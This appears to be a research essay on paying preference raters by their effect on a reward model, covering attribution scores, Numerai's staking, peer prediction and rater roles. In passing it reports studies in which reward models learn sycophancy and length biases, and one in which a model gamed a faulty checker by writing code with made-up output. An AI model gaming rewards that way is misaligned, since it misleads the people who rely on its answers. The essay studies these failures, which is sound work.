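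$$8 \times \text{NCORR} + 32 \times \text{NMMC}$$

with a maximum of $+2$ and a minimum of $-1$. NCORR and NMMC are newer versions of Numerai's scores for accuracy and contribution. Someone who stakes 100 NMR and scores 0.01 on NCORR and 0.005 on NMMC earns 24 NMR. If her NMMC is $-0.005$ instead, she loses 8 NMR, although her predictions were accurate enough to earn a positive NCORR. Numerai destroys the NMR that people lose, so it doesn't profit directly from bad predictions.

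Stakes solve two of the problems with paying raters by effect. People who submit random predictions can lose money, so they can't profit by keeping lucky gains while avoiding losses. Payment is also proportional to the stake, so within the limits on returns, splitting a stake between two accounts with the same predictions earns the same total. But a labelling company could hardly ask its raters to risk their own money.

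Participants also have to wait, because Numerai scores each round over 60 days and locks the stake until the round ends. Someone who enters every round has stakes in 64 unfinished rounds at once, so staking 1 NMR per round ties up 64 NMR.

For a time, Numerai paid users for something even closer to its final goal. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that under earlier scores, users could earn large payouts without adding much information to the fund's portfolio, because the fund limits certain kinds of risk. *True Contribution (TC)* describes a new score that accounted for these limits. Numerai ran the Meta Model through an optimiser with hundreds of risk constraints to produce a realistic portfolio, then used the gradient of that portfolio's return to estimate each user's contribution.

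In January 2024, Numerai stopped basing payouts on True Contribution and returned to MMC, although True Contribution was a more direct measure of effect. *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024) quotes three reasons from the company's announcement: MMC was more stable, users could calculate it themselves, and Numerai's own performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC.

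Something similar may have happened in Signals, another Numerai tournament. Numerai's *Meta Portfolio Contribution (MPC)* describes a score based on slightly increasing one user's stake and measuring the change in the combined portfolio's score. Numerai planned to replace this score in payouts from September 2026 with a formula based on NCORR and NMMC.

Numerai also has an advantage over labelling projects because it can eventually check predictions against stock prices, whereas a reference set for a reward model usually consists of other people's judgements.

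### Delay, cost and predictability

These schemes differ in how soon a worker learns her result, what the measurement costs and how well she can predict her pay:

| Basis of the score or pay | Delay | Cost of measurement | What the worker can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or tasks | None | None | The exact amount |
| Known-answer questions | Short | A few dozen questions with agreed answers | The reward for careful work, but not which questions count |
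| Repeated pairs | Until the second answer | Extra labels from the same rater | The reward for being consistent |
| Community Notes | Until a note has a status | Little, since the system already computes the status | Only as much as she can guess about other raters |
| Numerai | About 60 days | Little, since the combined model is an average | The formula, but not the market |
| Effect on a trained model | Until training and testing end | Gradients for every label, or extra training runs | Very little |

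Payment by effect does worst on predictability because a rater's pay depends on what other raters submit, which examples the developer puts in the reference set and random variation in training. A rater who knows that careful answers earn a bonus has a reason to be careful, but if the amount depends on whether a colleague labelled similar pairs last month, being careful may barely change her pay.

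Retraining also costs much more than repeated questions for the same information. In the earlier example, an average rater on a team of 40 raises a reward model's accuracy by 0.04 points, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Suppose that a rater who guesses on a fifth of her pairs has a fifth less effect. To detect the drop by retraining, with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss, a developer would need about 30,000 pairs of training runs. Repeated questions could detect the guessing with 200 to 1,900 extra labels. Influence functions would avoid the retraining, but each estimate would describe only one run.

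In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, a noisy measure also raises the wage bill. If a rater can't tell whether good work will lead to a good score, the company has to offer large bonuses to influence her behaviour and pay her extra for accepting the risk. An hourly wage avoids this risk, and the company can spend the savings on checking more labels.

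## Whether payment by effect favours learnable feedback

Even if a developer could measure every rater's effect on a model exactly and for free, payment by effect would overlook correct judgements that the model can't learn. Training can teach a model only patterns that it can represent. When a rater's labels follow such a pattern, they push the model in the same direction and their effects add up. Labels that follow no such pattern push it in different directions and largely cancel out, whether the rater was guessing or knew something that isn't in the text.

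### A careful rater and a coin-flipper

Take raters A and B again. A picks the correct response, which is the longer one half of the time, and B always picks the longer one. Their model sees only length and learns a single number, $b$. Now add a rater who flips a coin for every comparison, and train a separate model on 100 labels from each of them:

| Rater | Share of labels that are correct | $b$ | Loss on correct reference labels |
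|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flipper | about 50% | about 0 | about 1 |
| B | 50% | 1 | 2 |

The coin-flipper's $b$ won't be exactly 0, but it will usually be between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. A's $b$ would vary just as much if her comparisons were a random sample instead of a perfectly balanced one.

Any attribution score that works through this model gives A and the coin-flipper the same results on average. In a random sample of comparisons, both pick the longer response half of the time, independently from one comparison to the next, so the model gets statistically identical data from each. Retraining, influence functions and Shapley values all start from that data. When paired with B, for example, A has a leave-one-out value of $+0.75$, and the coin-flipper averages $+0.7475$.

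A developer could separate them by putting some of the same comparisons in the reference set and using a model large enough to memorise the answers. But those comparisons would just be control questions, and checking A's labels directly against the answers takes less work than training a model first.

If A spends an hour checking facts and the coin-flipper finishes in five minutes, equal pay gives A a good reason to start flipping coins.

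### What the size and the sign of an effect reward

Suppose $n$ raters supply equal numbers of labels, and let $m_r$ be the value of $b$ that rater $r$'s labels would produce alone. Removing that rater changes $b$ by

$$\frac{b - m_r}{n - 1}$$

In a team of 39 raters like A and one like B, $b$ is 0.025. Removing B changes $b$ by 0.025, while removing any other rater changes it by about 0.0006. If the developer pays by size of effect, B earns 39 times as much as each of his careful colleagues.

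In a team of 39 raters like B and one like A, the numbers swap and A earns the most. A rater who flipped a coin in her place would earn the same on average, so the swap is less fair than it sounds. Paying by size of effect rewards raters for differing from their colleagues in a way that affects the model, whether or not they are right.

Signed effect does better if the reference labels are correct. In the team with only one rater like B, his leave-one-out value is $-0.0006$ and each of the others gets $+0.00003$. As before, the others' value comes only from diluting B's habit, so a team that never makes a mistake earns nothing.

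Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a much more general version of this. They consider a "student" model that learns from "supervisors", which could be other models, simple rules or human experts. Write a supervisor's labels as $f + e$, where $f$ is the correct answer and $e$ is the supervisor's error. In their main case, the student keeps the part of any pattern that it can represent, written $Pf$ or $Pe$, and discards the rest. Its expected loss is then

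$$\|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

The first term is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, which is the same whoever does the labelling. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. A makes no errors, and the coin-flipper's errors have no pattern for the student to copy, so neither adds to the loss, while B adds 1.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's loss is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also prove that unlabelled data can't reveal which supervisors are more valuable to the student. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. They tested only synthetic data, and their theory covers only linear students trained with squared error,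 so their results don't establish how large the gap is for a real reward model.

### Random and systematic errors in training

Early evidence that random errors cancel came from image recognition. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network was right 91% of the time. This is possible because $n$ consistent labels push a model $n$ times as hard as one label, whereas $n$ random labels typically add up to only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the push of one. With 10,000 labels each, B would push about 100 times as hard as the coin-flipper.

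Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. These did little extra harm until the most common wrong digit was almost as likely as the right one. But those errors depended only on which digit an image showed, while B's depend on something else in the model's input.

Reward models can also learn from labels that include a lot of guesses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on which guessing gets about 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the training labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. The models also tolerated systematic calibration errors in the ratings, so consistent errors aren't always harmful. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed a third of 300,000 preference labels, and the reward models still improved roughly as the theory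 predicted, though they may have needed more data to average out the noise.

A more direct test holds the error rate fixed and changes only the pattern of errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of how strong models learn from weaker supervisors. They created several sets of labels with the same error rate, reversing the labels of randomly chosen examples in one set and of the examples with the longest prompts in another. With random errors, models often kept improving throughout training and didn't learn the mistakes. They began to copy the errors on the longest prompts much sooner than they copied those of a real weak model.

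Systematic errors can do further damage when a language model learns from the resulting rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of these studies, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do arithmetic using checkers with deliberately introduced errors. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model's accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code with made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic.

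These were automatic checkers, not people, but a reward model that has learned B's habit has a similar weakness. A language model can easily write longer responses, so it can get the reward for length without improving at anything else.

However, random errors can be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's score on a maths test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. With preference labels, raters also disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models tend to memorise the resulting mistakes.

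Real careless raters don't answer purely at random either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, which looks like pure noise. But the less consistent raters of harmful content, mentioned earlier, also tended to see less harm, so their inconsistency leaned in one direction and would not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. Like B's, her labels would pass any consistency check, and a model could easily learn from them.

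Errors may also lean the same way because raters share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The paper shows that averaging would not remove such a shift, but the shift itself is still a hypothesis.

### Length, lists and agreement in preference data

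If models favour learnable feedback, reward models should pick up simple features of the text more strongly than people's judgements justify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the features correlated at $-0.12$ with people's preferences but at $+0.36$ with a strong reward model's. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the judges 39.4% of the time.

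Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the models in the controlled test. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time.

Part of the explanation may be that a reward model turns a tendency into a rule. Suppose list formatting is the only difference the model can detect, and it fits the 65.5% exactly. It then scores the list 0.64 points higher every time. Even the 54.4% for jargon would give a 0.18-point difference, which is enough for the response with jargon to score higher whenever the responses are otherwise equal.

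The raters may have preferred the responses with lists because those responses were better organised or more complete, not because they liked lists. The model may then have learned the formatting because it was easier to detect than organisation or completeness. A careful rater's labels can therefore also teach a model a bad habit, and she may get a higher attribution score for it.

Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour responses that affirm the user's view, the learned reward will favour agreement with the user. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added "Yes, you are right" to training responses and found that even a stock phrase can mislead a standard reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but the four newer ones did much better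 than the oldest, so developers seem to be making progress.

Removing one feature at a time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small Llama model for length while training it against a reward model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training had reinforced another feature instead, one that the reward model also scored highly.

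The same could happen with a reference set. If the developer designs one to catch raters who favour long answers, a rater who always picks the more confident answer might still score well. None of these studies valued individual raters, though, so they show what reward models learn easily but not how much a rater would have earned by supplying it.

### Selecting examples that a model can learn

Some training methods favour learnable examples on purpose. Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed a method called RHO-LOSS, which scores each labelled example by

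$$\ell_{\text{current}}(x, y) - \ell_{\text{holdout}}(x, y)$$

where $\ell_{\text{current}}$ is the loss of the model in training and $\ell_{\text{holdout}}$ is the loss of another model, trained on separate data. The developer trains on the examples with the highest scores. If the current model already gets an example right, its loss is low and so is the score. If the label is wrong or impossible to predict, both losses are high and the score is again low. The highest scores go to examples that the current model gets wrong but that other data has made predictable. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) later applied the same idea to reinforcement learning.

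Consider the rater who phones every pharmacy. The current model gives each reply an equal chance, so its loss on her label is 0.69. The holdout model can't do any better, so its loss is also 0.69. Her score is zero, and a coin-flipper would get the same. (If the holdout labels came from colleagues who always say "no", her correct "yes" labels would score below zero.)

Skipping labels that can't improve the model is reasonable during training. Each training step costs money, the developer has already bought the labels, and skipping one does its rater no harm. Li and Cai's results also support this, since a student's loss depends on the errors it inherits rather than on its supervisors' accuracy.

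Raters usually don't choose which questions they label, so paying them only for labels that improve the model can be unfair. If the developer assigns grammar questions to one careful rater and questions about pharmacy hours to another, only the first can earn anything, although both did exactly what the developer asked. A developer who buys labels to improve a model could fairly refuse to pay for labels that don't if the suppliers decided what to sell.

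The score also depends on which holdout model the developer uses. Developers often use a small one to save computation, but a small model may be unable to learn subtle judgements that the main model could. It would then have a high loss on an expert's labels, and the method would treat them as noise. This would waste good training data, and if pay depended on the score, the expert would also earn less because the developer chose a smaller holdout model.

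Labels that can't improve a model may also be valuable for testing it. A developer needs correct reference labels to discover that B's habit is harmful, and A is the right person to supply them. If the developer instead uses A's labels for training and pays by effect, she may earn nothing for work that would have been essential in the reference set.

### Whether stronger models would solve the problem

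A stronger model can detect more in the text, so it should learn more from a rater like A. Suppose the model can detect length and also some other clue, such as whether the figures in a response add up, which points to the correct response 75% of the time. Training on A's labels alone now lowers the loss on correct reference labels from 1 to 0.75. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.36. Training on the coin-flipper's labels still leaves the loss at about 1, so the two raters now differ in signed effect.

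Li and Cai's formula leads to the same conclusion. The first term, the part of the truth the student misses, shrinks as the student becomes able to represent more. In the limit, the student's loss depends only on the supervisor's errors and would be 0 for A, 1 for the coin-flipper and 2 for B, so payment by signed effect would then reward accuracy. But the second term grows or stays the same, because the student can also represent more of its supervisors' mistakes.

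Research gives some reason for optimism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses differences in the two models' knowledge to explain how a model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for a simplified model that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and use its earlier training for harder ones that the teacher can't capture. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did.

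But Burns and colleagues doubt that this will last, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. To see what might happen, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. Students normally closed about 20% of the gap between their supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, but they closed almost none of it when the prompt included the answer.

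Shortcuts can also keep a stronger student from improving on its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study teachers whose labels may rely on a misleading clue, as when a model recognises cows by the pasture behind them. They prove for a form of linear regression that a student with enough labels always improves on its teacher if unusual cases are equally common in both models' training data. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels.

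Making the reward model stronger doesn't help when the text doesn't contain the answer, as with the pharmacies' opening hours. The model would still have to look them up, and once it could, the developer would need the rater less.

### Asking raters for reasons and corrections

Developers can also make correct feedback easier to learn by collecting more than a choice between two responses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates six kinds of feedback, including corrections and descriptions. The rater who phones the pharmacies could write down the hours she was told. If developers give the reward model her notes alongside the replies, it can learn to prefer the reply that matches them. Her labels would then also help with new pharmacies, provided someone supplies their opening hours.

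Another option is to have the reward model score responses on a list of criteria, known as a rubric. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues that this limits the bias a model can learn from preference labels, because the model is less able to learn a bias that depends on information the rubric leaves out. B's habit would do less damage under a rubric that ignored length. But when the rubric included sycophancy, the reward model learned to favour it, even though the guidelines behind the preference labels discouraged it. The paper suggests preventing this by fixing in advance whether each criterion may count for or against a response.

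Raters' reasons need checking, because B could write "more thorough" next to every choice, and a model would learn that pattern as easily as it learned his preference for length.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, propose using evidence from outside the model. They point out that standard valuation methods can credit a corrupted example that happens to lower the loss, and they distinguish finding out who supplied good data from finding out whose data mattered. Their system weights each example by how well its gradient agrees with those of similar examples, whether anyone has verified it, its contributor's record and its age.

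The gradient check alone would probably not help A, since half of her labels contradict B's habit and could look like outliers. Verification could help her, but only if it is reliable. When Zahn and colleagues multiplied the scores together and the outside evidence was random, the system performed up to 85% worse than one that used gradients alone. For the pharmacy labels, reliable verification could mean just phoning ten of the pharmacies again, since a rater who flipped a coin for each label would have about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right.

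## Whether payment by effect favours popular feedback

The calculations for raters A and B have so far assumed a reference set with correct labels. Suppose instead that colleagues who share B's habit labelled it, so that the longer response wins every reference comparison. The loss is then

$$F(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(x - bx)^2\big] = (1 - b)^2$$

With both raters' labels, $b$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Without A the loss falls to 0, and without B it rises to 1. The two raters' leave-one-out values trade places:

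| Reference labels | A, leave-one-out | B, leave-one-out | A, Shapley | B, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Always the longer response | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.875 |

The Shapley values do not swap exactly. A model trained on no labels gives no weight to length, which is ideal for the correct reference set but leaves much to learn for the other, so B gets extra credit for labels that train the model to use length.

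### One dissenter in a team of ten

If raters like B are common enough to label the reference set, they are probably common in the training team too, and their labels will be redundant. Suppose a team has nine raters like B and one like A, each supplying the same number of labels, so $b$ is 0.9. On the length-labelled reference set, removing one B raises the loss only from 0.0100 to 0.0123, so each B has a leave-one-out value of about 0.002. Removing all nine would raise the loss to 1, so their shared habit is worth 0.99 to the model's score, but each rater gets credit for very little of that.

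On a correctly labelled reference set, A's value is $+0.19$ and each B's is $-0.02$. A lone dissenter can therefore earn far more than her colleagues if the reference set is right. (So, again, can a coin-flipper.)

Many reference sets will fall somewhere in between. If a share $q$ of the reference labels follow length and the rest follow correctness, the loss is

$$F(b) = 1 - 2qb + b^2$$

which is lowest at $b = q$. Payment by signed effect thus rewards raters for moving the model towards whatever mixture of habits the reference set contains.

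This makes it important how a developer turns several people's votes into reference labels. If the developer takes each label from one randomly chosen member of the team, $q$ is 0.9. If the developer uses majority votes, $q$ is 1 and A's opinion disappears. The values below keep the reference set fixed when a rater leaves the training data:

| Reference labels | A, leave-one-out | Each B, leave-one-out | A, Shapley | Each B, Shapley |
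|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.190 | −0.020 | +0.331 | −0.127 |
| One random rater per comparison | +0.010 | +0.0001 | −0.016 | +0.092 |
| Majority vote | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.055 | +0.116 |

With labels from random raters, leave-one-out gives A about 80 times as much as each B, while the Shapley value gives her a negative amount. The Shapley value also counts what each B would add to a small team, where their shared habit isn't redundant yet, so it credits shared mistakes as well as shared contributions.

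An expert reference set can contain many errors and still expose the habit in this team. A's leave-one-out value stays positive until 95% of the reference labels follow length, and each B's value stays negative until 89% do. The set must be much more accurate when most of the raters are good. With nine raters like A and one like B, B's value turns positive once more than 5% of the reference labels follow length. Since the longer response is correct half of the time, that can happen when only 2.5% of the labels are wrong.

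Chance can have the same effect. In about 16% of random sets of 400 correctly labelled comparisons, the longer response is correct often enough to give B a positive value. A developer can prevent this by including equal numbers of comparisons in which the longer and the shorter response is correct, but can balance the set this way only for habits that somebody has thought of.

### Paying raters for agreement

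Experts are expensive, and economists have long studied how to get honest answers that nobody can check. Their main proposal is *peer prediction*, which compares a person's response with those of their peers (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020, *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*). The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree, so both can collect the full payment by always choosing the first response.

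Better versions subtract the agreement one would expect by chance. One of them gives rater $i$, compared with peer $k$ on item $j$, the score

$$\mathbb{1}[r_{ij} = r_{kj}] - \sum_s F_i(s)\,F_k(s)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is $i$'s answer and $F_i(s)$ is how often $i$ gives the answer $s$ on items that $k$ hasn't judged. Two raters who always choose the first response now score $1 - 1 = 0$. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time, and make mistakes independently, agree on 68% of pairs and score 0.18 on average.

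Two raters who always pick the longer response score even higher, at 0.5 each, which is almost three times the careful raters' score. They agree every time, and the formula subtracts only 0.5 because the longer response comes first in half of the pairs.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only the raters' reports and has no advance information about how their observations are related. They had in mind students grading each other's essays, who can see an essay's length at a glance. They argue that the scheme has no way to identify which observation the reports are based on, so if one kind of report pays at least as well as another, it might be the kind that requires no work. There are therefore always situations where everyone would be better off if they all reported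 the observation that takes no work.

People told the truth in several of the reviewed experiments, but in one they coordinated on uninformative answers. Raters who already share a habit wouldn't need to coordinate to give matching answers.

According to *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020), peer prediction gives the more accurate of two classifiers a higher expected score if the two possible answers are equally common, the peers' answers tend to agree, and their errors are independent given the correct answer. Preference pairs shown in random order satisfy the first condition. A team of raters like B violates independence, because its members all make the same mistakes on the same pairs.

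### Checking a few answers in secret

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. The developer secretly picks some of a rater's answers, compares them with a trusted person's, and pays a bonus that depends on the match. All other answers earn a fixed amount. Being careful is worthwhile if the developer checks each answer with a probability of at least

$$p = \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[\text{bonus} \mid \text{careful}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{bonus} \mid \text{cheap}]}$$

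where $c$ is the cost of the effort and both bonuses are for an answer that the developer checks.

Suppose the bonus is $5 for matching an expert who is right 90% of the time. A careful rater who is right 80% of the time will match the expert on 74% of pairs, if their errors are independent, and someone who picks the longer response will match on 50%. The difference is worth $1.20 per checked pair. If a rater values the effort of judging a pair carefully at 12 cents, checking one pair in ten is enough to cover it. The bonuses would average 37 cents per pair judged, a cost that Gao and colleagues leave out because they were thinking of rewards like grades and badges.

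Gao and colleagues prove that a developer who also pays for agreement between raters needs more checks. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions and covers every scheme of this kind that they knew of. If a rater's colleagues all judge by length, paying for agreement gives her a reason to do the same, and the checks have to outweigh that too. Gao and colleagues also report that a grading system based only on such checks worked well over three years in a large class.

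Hidden checks avoid redundancy, because ten careful raters can all earn the bonus even if the model would be just as good without any one of them. But the checks don't show whether the model learned anything from a label, and they are only as reliable as the expert. If the expert in the example slips into choosing the longer response on 30% of pairs, the careful rater's advantage falls from $1.20 to 9 cents, which wouldn't cover 12 cents of effort even if every pair were checked.

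*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people with little time or little familiarity with the task. A developer who relies on checks should probably pay a decent fixed wage as well.

### A trained model as the peer

In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) replace the human peer with a model. To score a rater, the developer trains a classifier on the other raters' labels and uses it to predict the label for each of her items. In the simplest version, the developer pays her a fixed sum for each label that matches the prediction. The developer needs only two classifiers, each trained on the labels from one half of the raters and used to score the other half. Most items need a label from only one rater.

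This scheme is closely related to payment by effect, but it measures how well the model's predictions match a rater's labels, whereas a leave-one-out value measures how her labels change the predictions. Liu and Chen prove that careful, honest labelling is an equilibrium if there are enough labels. They also show that everyone giving the same label to everything is not an equilibrium.

Their proof requires that some classifier of limited complexity can beat guessing, so the task has to be learnable. It also requires that a rater's chance of making a mistake depends only on the correct label. The training can then correct for mistakes by replacing the loss $\ell$ with

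$$\tilde\ell(t, y) = \frac{(1 - p_{-y})\,\ell(t, y) - p_{y}\,\ell(t, -y)}{1 - p_{+} - p_{-}}$$

where $t$ is the model's prediction, $y$ is the reported label ($+1$ or $-1$), and $p_y$ is the chance that a rater mislabels an item whose correct label is $y$. If raters get 20% of both kinds of item wrong, the corrected loss is $(0.8\,\ell(t, y) - 0.2\,\ell(t, -y))/0.6$. Averaged over the raters' mistakes, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. The developer can estimate the error rates by giving a few items to two raters and counting how often they agree.

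B's mistakes depend on length, so the correction can't remove them. In the team with nine raters like B, the classifier learns to predict the longer response. Each B agrees with the classifier every time and A agrees with it half of the time, so A earns half as much as each B.

In a team with nine raters like A and one like B, the result depends on what the classifier can detect. If its only input is length, it can't learn what the careful raters are doing. If it also has a clue that points to the correct response 75% of the time, each A will match the classifier on 75% of pairs and B on only 50%. The scheme works when most raters are right for reasons a model can learn. In the pharmacy example, a classifier trained on the labels of the colleagues who always say "no" would match them every time, but would match the rater who phones every pharmacy only half of the time.

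### Answers that are more popular than expected

A minority can be right because it knows something that the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, try to find such cases by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

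One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. The people who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

The method could work for the pharmacies. Suppose three raters in ten phone each pharmacy, the other seven always say "no", and everyone knows this. If a pharmacy opens on Sunday, 30% of raters will say "yes". The three who phoned will predict 30%, and the other seven, who think it equally likely that 30% or nobody will say "yes", will predict 15%. The average prediction is 19.5%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. If the pharmacy is closed, nobody says "yes" but the average prediction is 10.5%, so "no" is surprisingly popular. The method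 gets every pharmacy right, while a majority vote is right about half the time.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions diagnosed from photographs and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but by only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that recruited people from the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Average predictions in that study were mostly between 40% and 60%, which gave the method little opportunity to overturn a majority.

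A developer could use the method to label a reference set, but would need several raters per question because the method can't distinguish a single dissenter's knowledge from a random guess. The method also depends on someone knowing the answer, so it can't find an informed minority if all of the raters prefer long responses without noticing.

The same two questions can also determine pay. To discourage dishonest predictions, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, which scores predictions for accuracy and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the votes to its predicted share. For a pharmacy that opens, "yes" earns $\ln(30/19.5) = +0.43$ and "no" earns $\ln(70/80.5) = -0.14$. For one that is closed, "no" earns $+0.11$. If half of the pharmacies open, a rater who phones averages $+0.27$ per answer, and one who always says "no" averages $-0.01$.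 Under payment by effect, the rater who phones earned nothing for the same work.

A developer who wants to assess raters over many questions could use the extension of the approach in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017), which estimates each person's expertise.

### What counts as correct when raters' values differ

A pharmacy's opening hours are a fact, but raters also judge whether a joke is offensive or a tone too formal. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to choose and check raters depends on what their judgements are for. He distinguishes three roles:

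- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The InstructGPT team described its work this way and, in selecting raters, tended to turn down those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.
- *Evidence*: raters help the designers find out something, which may be a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.
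- *Authority*: raters represent the public and have some right to decide what the system should do, for example on political controversies.

Who should label the reference set depends on the raters' role. If raters are an extension of the designers, the designers should label it, and if they like long answers, B is correct. If raters supply facts, the labels should come from people who know or can check. If raters are evidence of what a community thinks, a representative sample of that community should label the set, and the labels should preserve its disagreements. Coyne recommends recording the percentage of people who hold each view instead of only the majority's verdict. In the team of ten, this choice changes the sign of A's leave-one-out value, which is slightly positive with labels from random raters and negative with majority votes.

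Payment by signed effect doesn't suit the authority role, and a flat fee makes more sense. Paying by effect would be like paying members of a parliament according to how well their votes matched an answer key.

Coyne also warns that developers sometimes mix these roles by accident, for instance by recruiting a representative group and then removing the people who disagree with the designers. A quality check can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people judging whether a prompt was harmful, and found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. A comparison with panels from a random half would have been useful, since some verdicts will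 change by chance.

Their measure of inconsistency may favour certain values. It compares how much a rater's harm scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of that rater's prompts. A rater who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous will look less consistent than one who rates them all as dangerous, though the first may be drawing finer distinctions. If a developer let only the most consistent raters label the reference set, a rater's pay could depend on sharing their stricter standard.

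### Separate scores for separate groups

A developer can score each rater on several reference sets instead of choosing one as the standard. Suppose that length is purely a matter of taste in the team of ten, and that people like A label one set and people like B label another. A's leave-one-out value is $+0.19$ on the first set and $-0.01$ on the second, while each B's values are $-0.02$ and $+0.002$. A single score would not show that A helps the first group a great deal and barely harms the second.

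Pay still has to be a single number, so the developer must choose how to weight the groups. Weighting them by their size in the team gives A $+0.01$ and each B $+0.0001$, while weighting them equally gives A $+0.09$ and each B $-0.009$. According to Coyne, both evidence and authority can justify giving a minority extra weight, but extension probably can't. Community Notes avoids choosing group weights by looking for notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, but many questions of taste have no answer that people with different viewpoints would all rate well.

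Separate reference sets for each group also work only if the group's members tend to agree. Ali and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from separate demographic groups, found that even people in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. A rater could therefore score badly on her own group's reference set. Coyne also suggests using different raters and checks for factual accuracy, style and offensiveness. A developer could then pay by effect only for factual questions with a trustworthy reference set.

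Raters who care about how the model behaves may also have a reason to lie that is unrelated to pay. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single rater who exaggerates can, in the worst case, ruin the result of one existing method. They also prove that any method that never gives any of $k$ raters a reason to misreport in some cases achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction.

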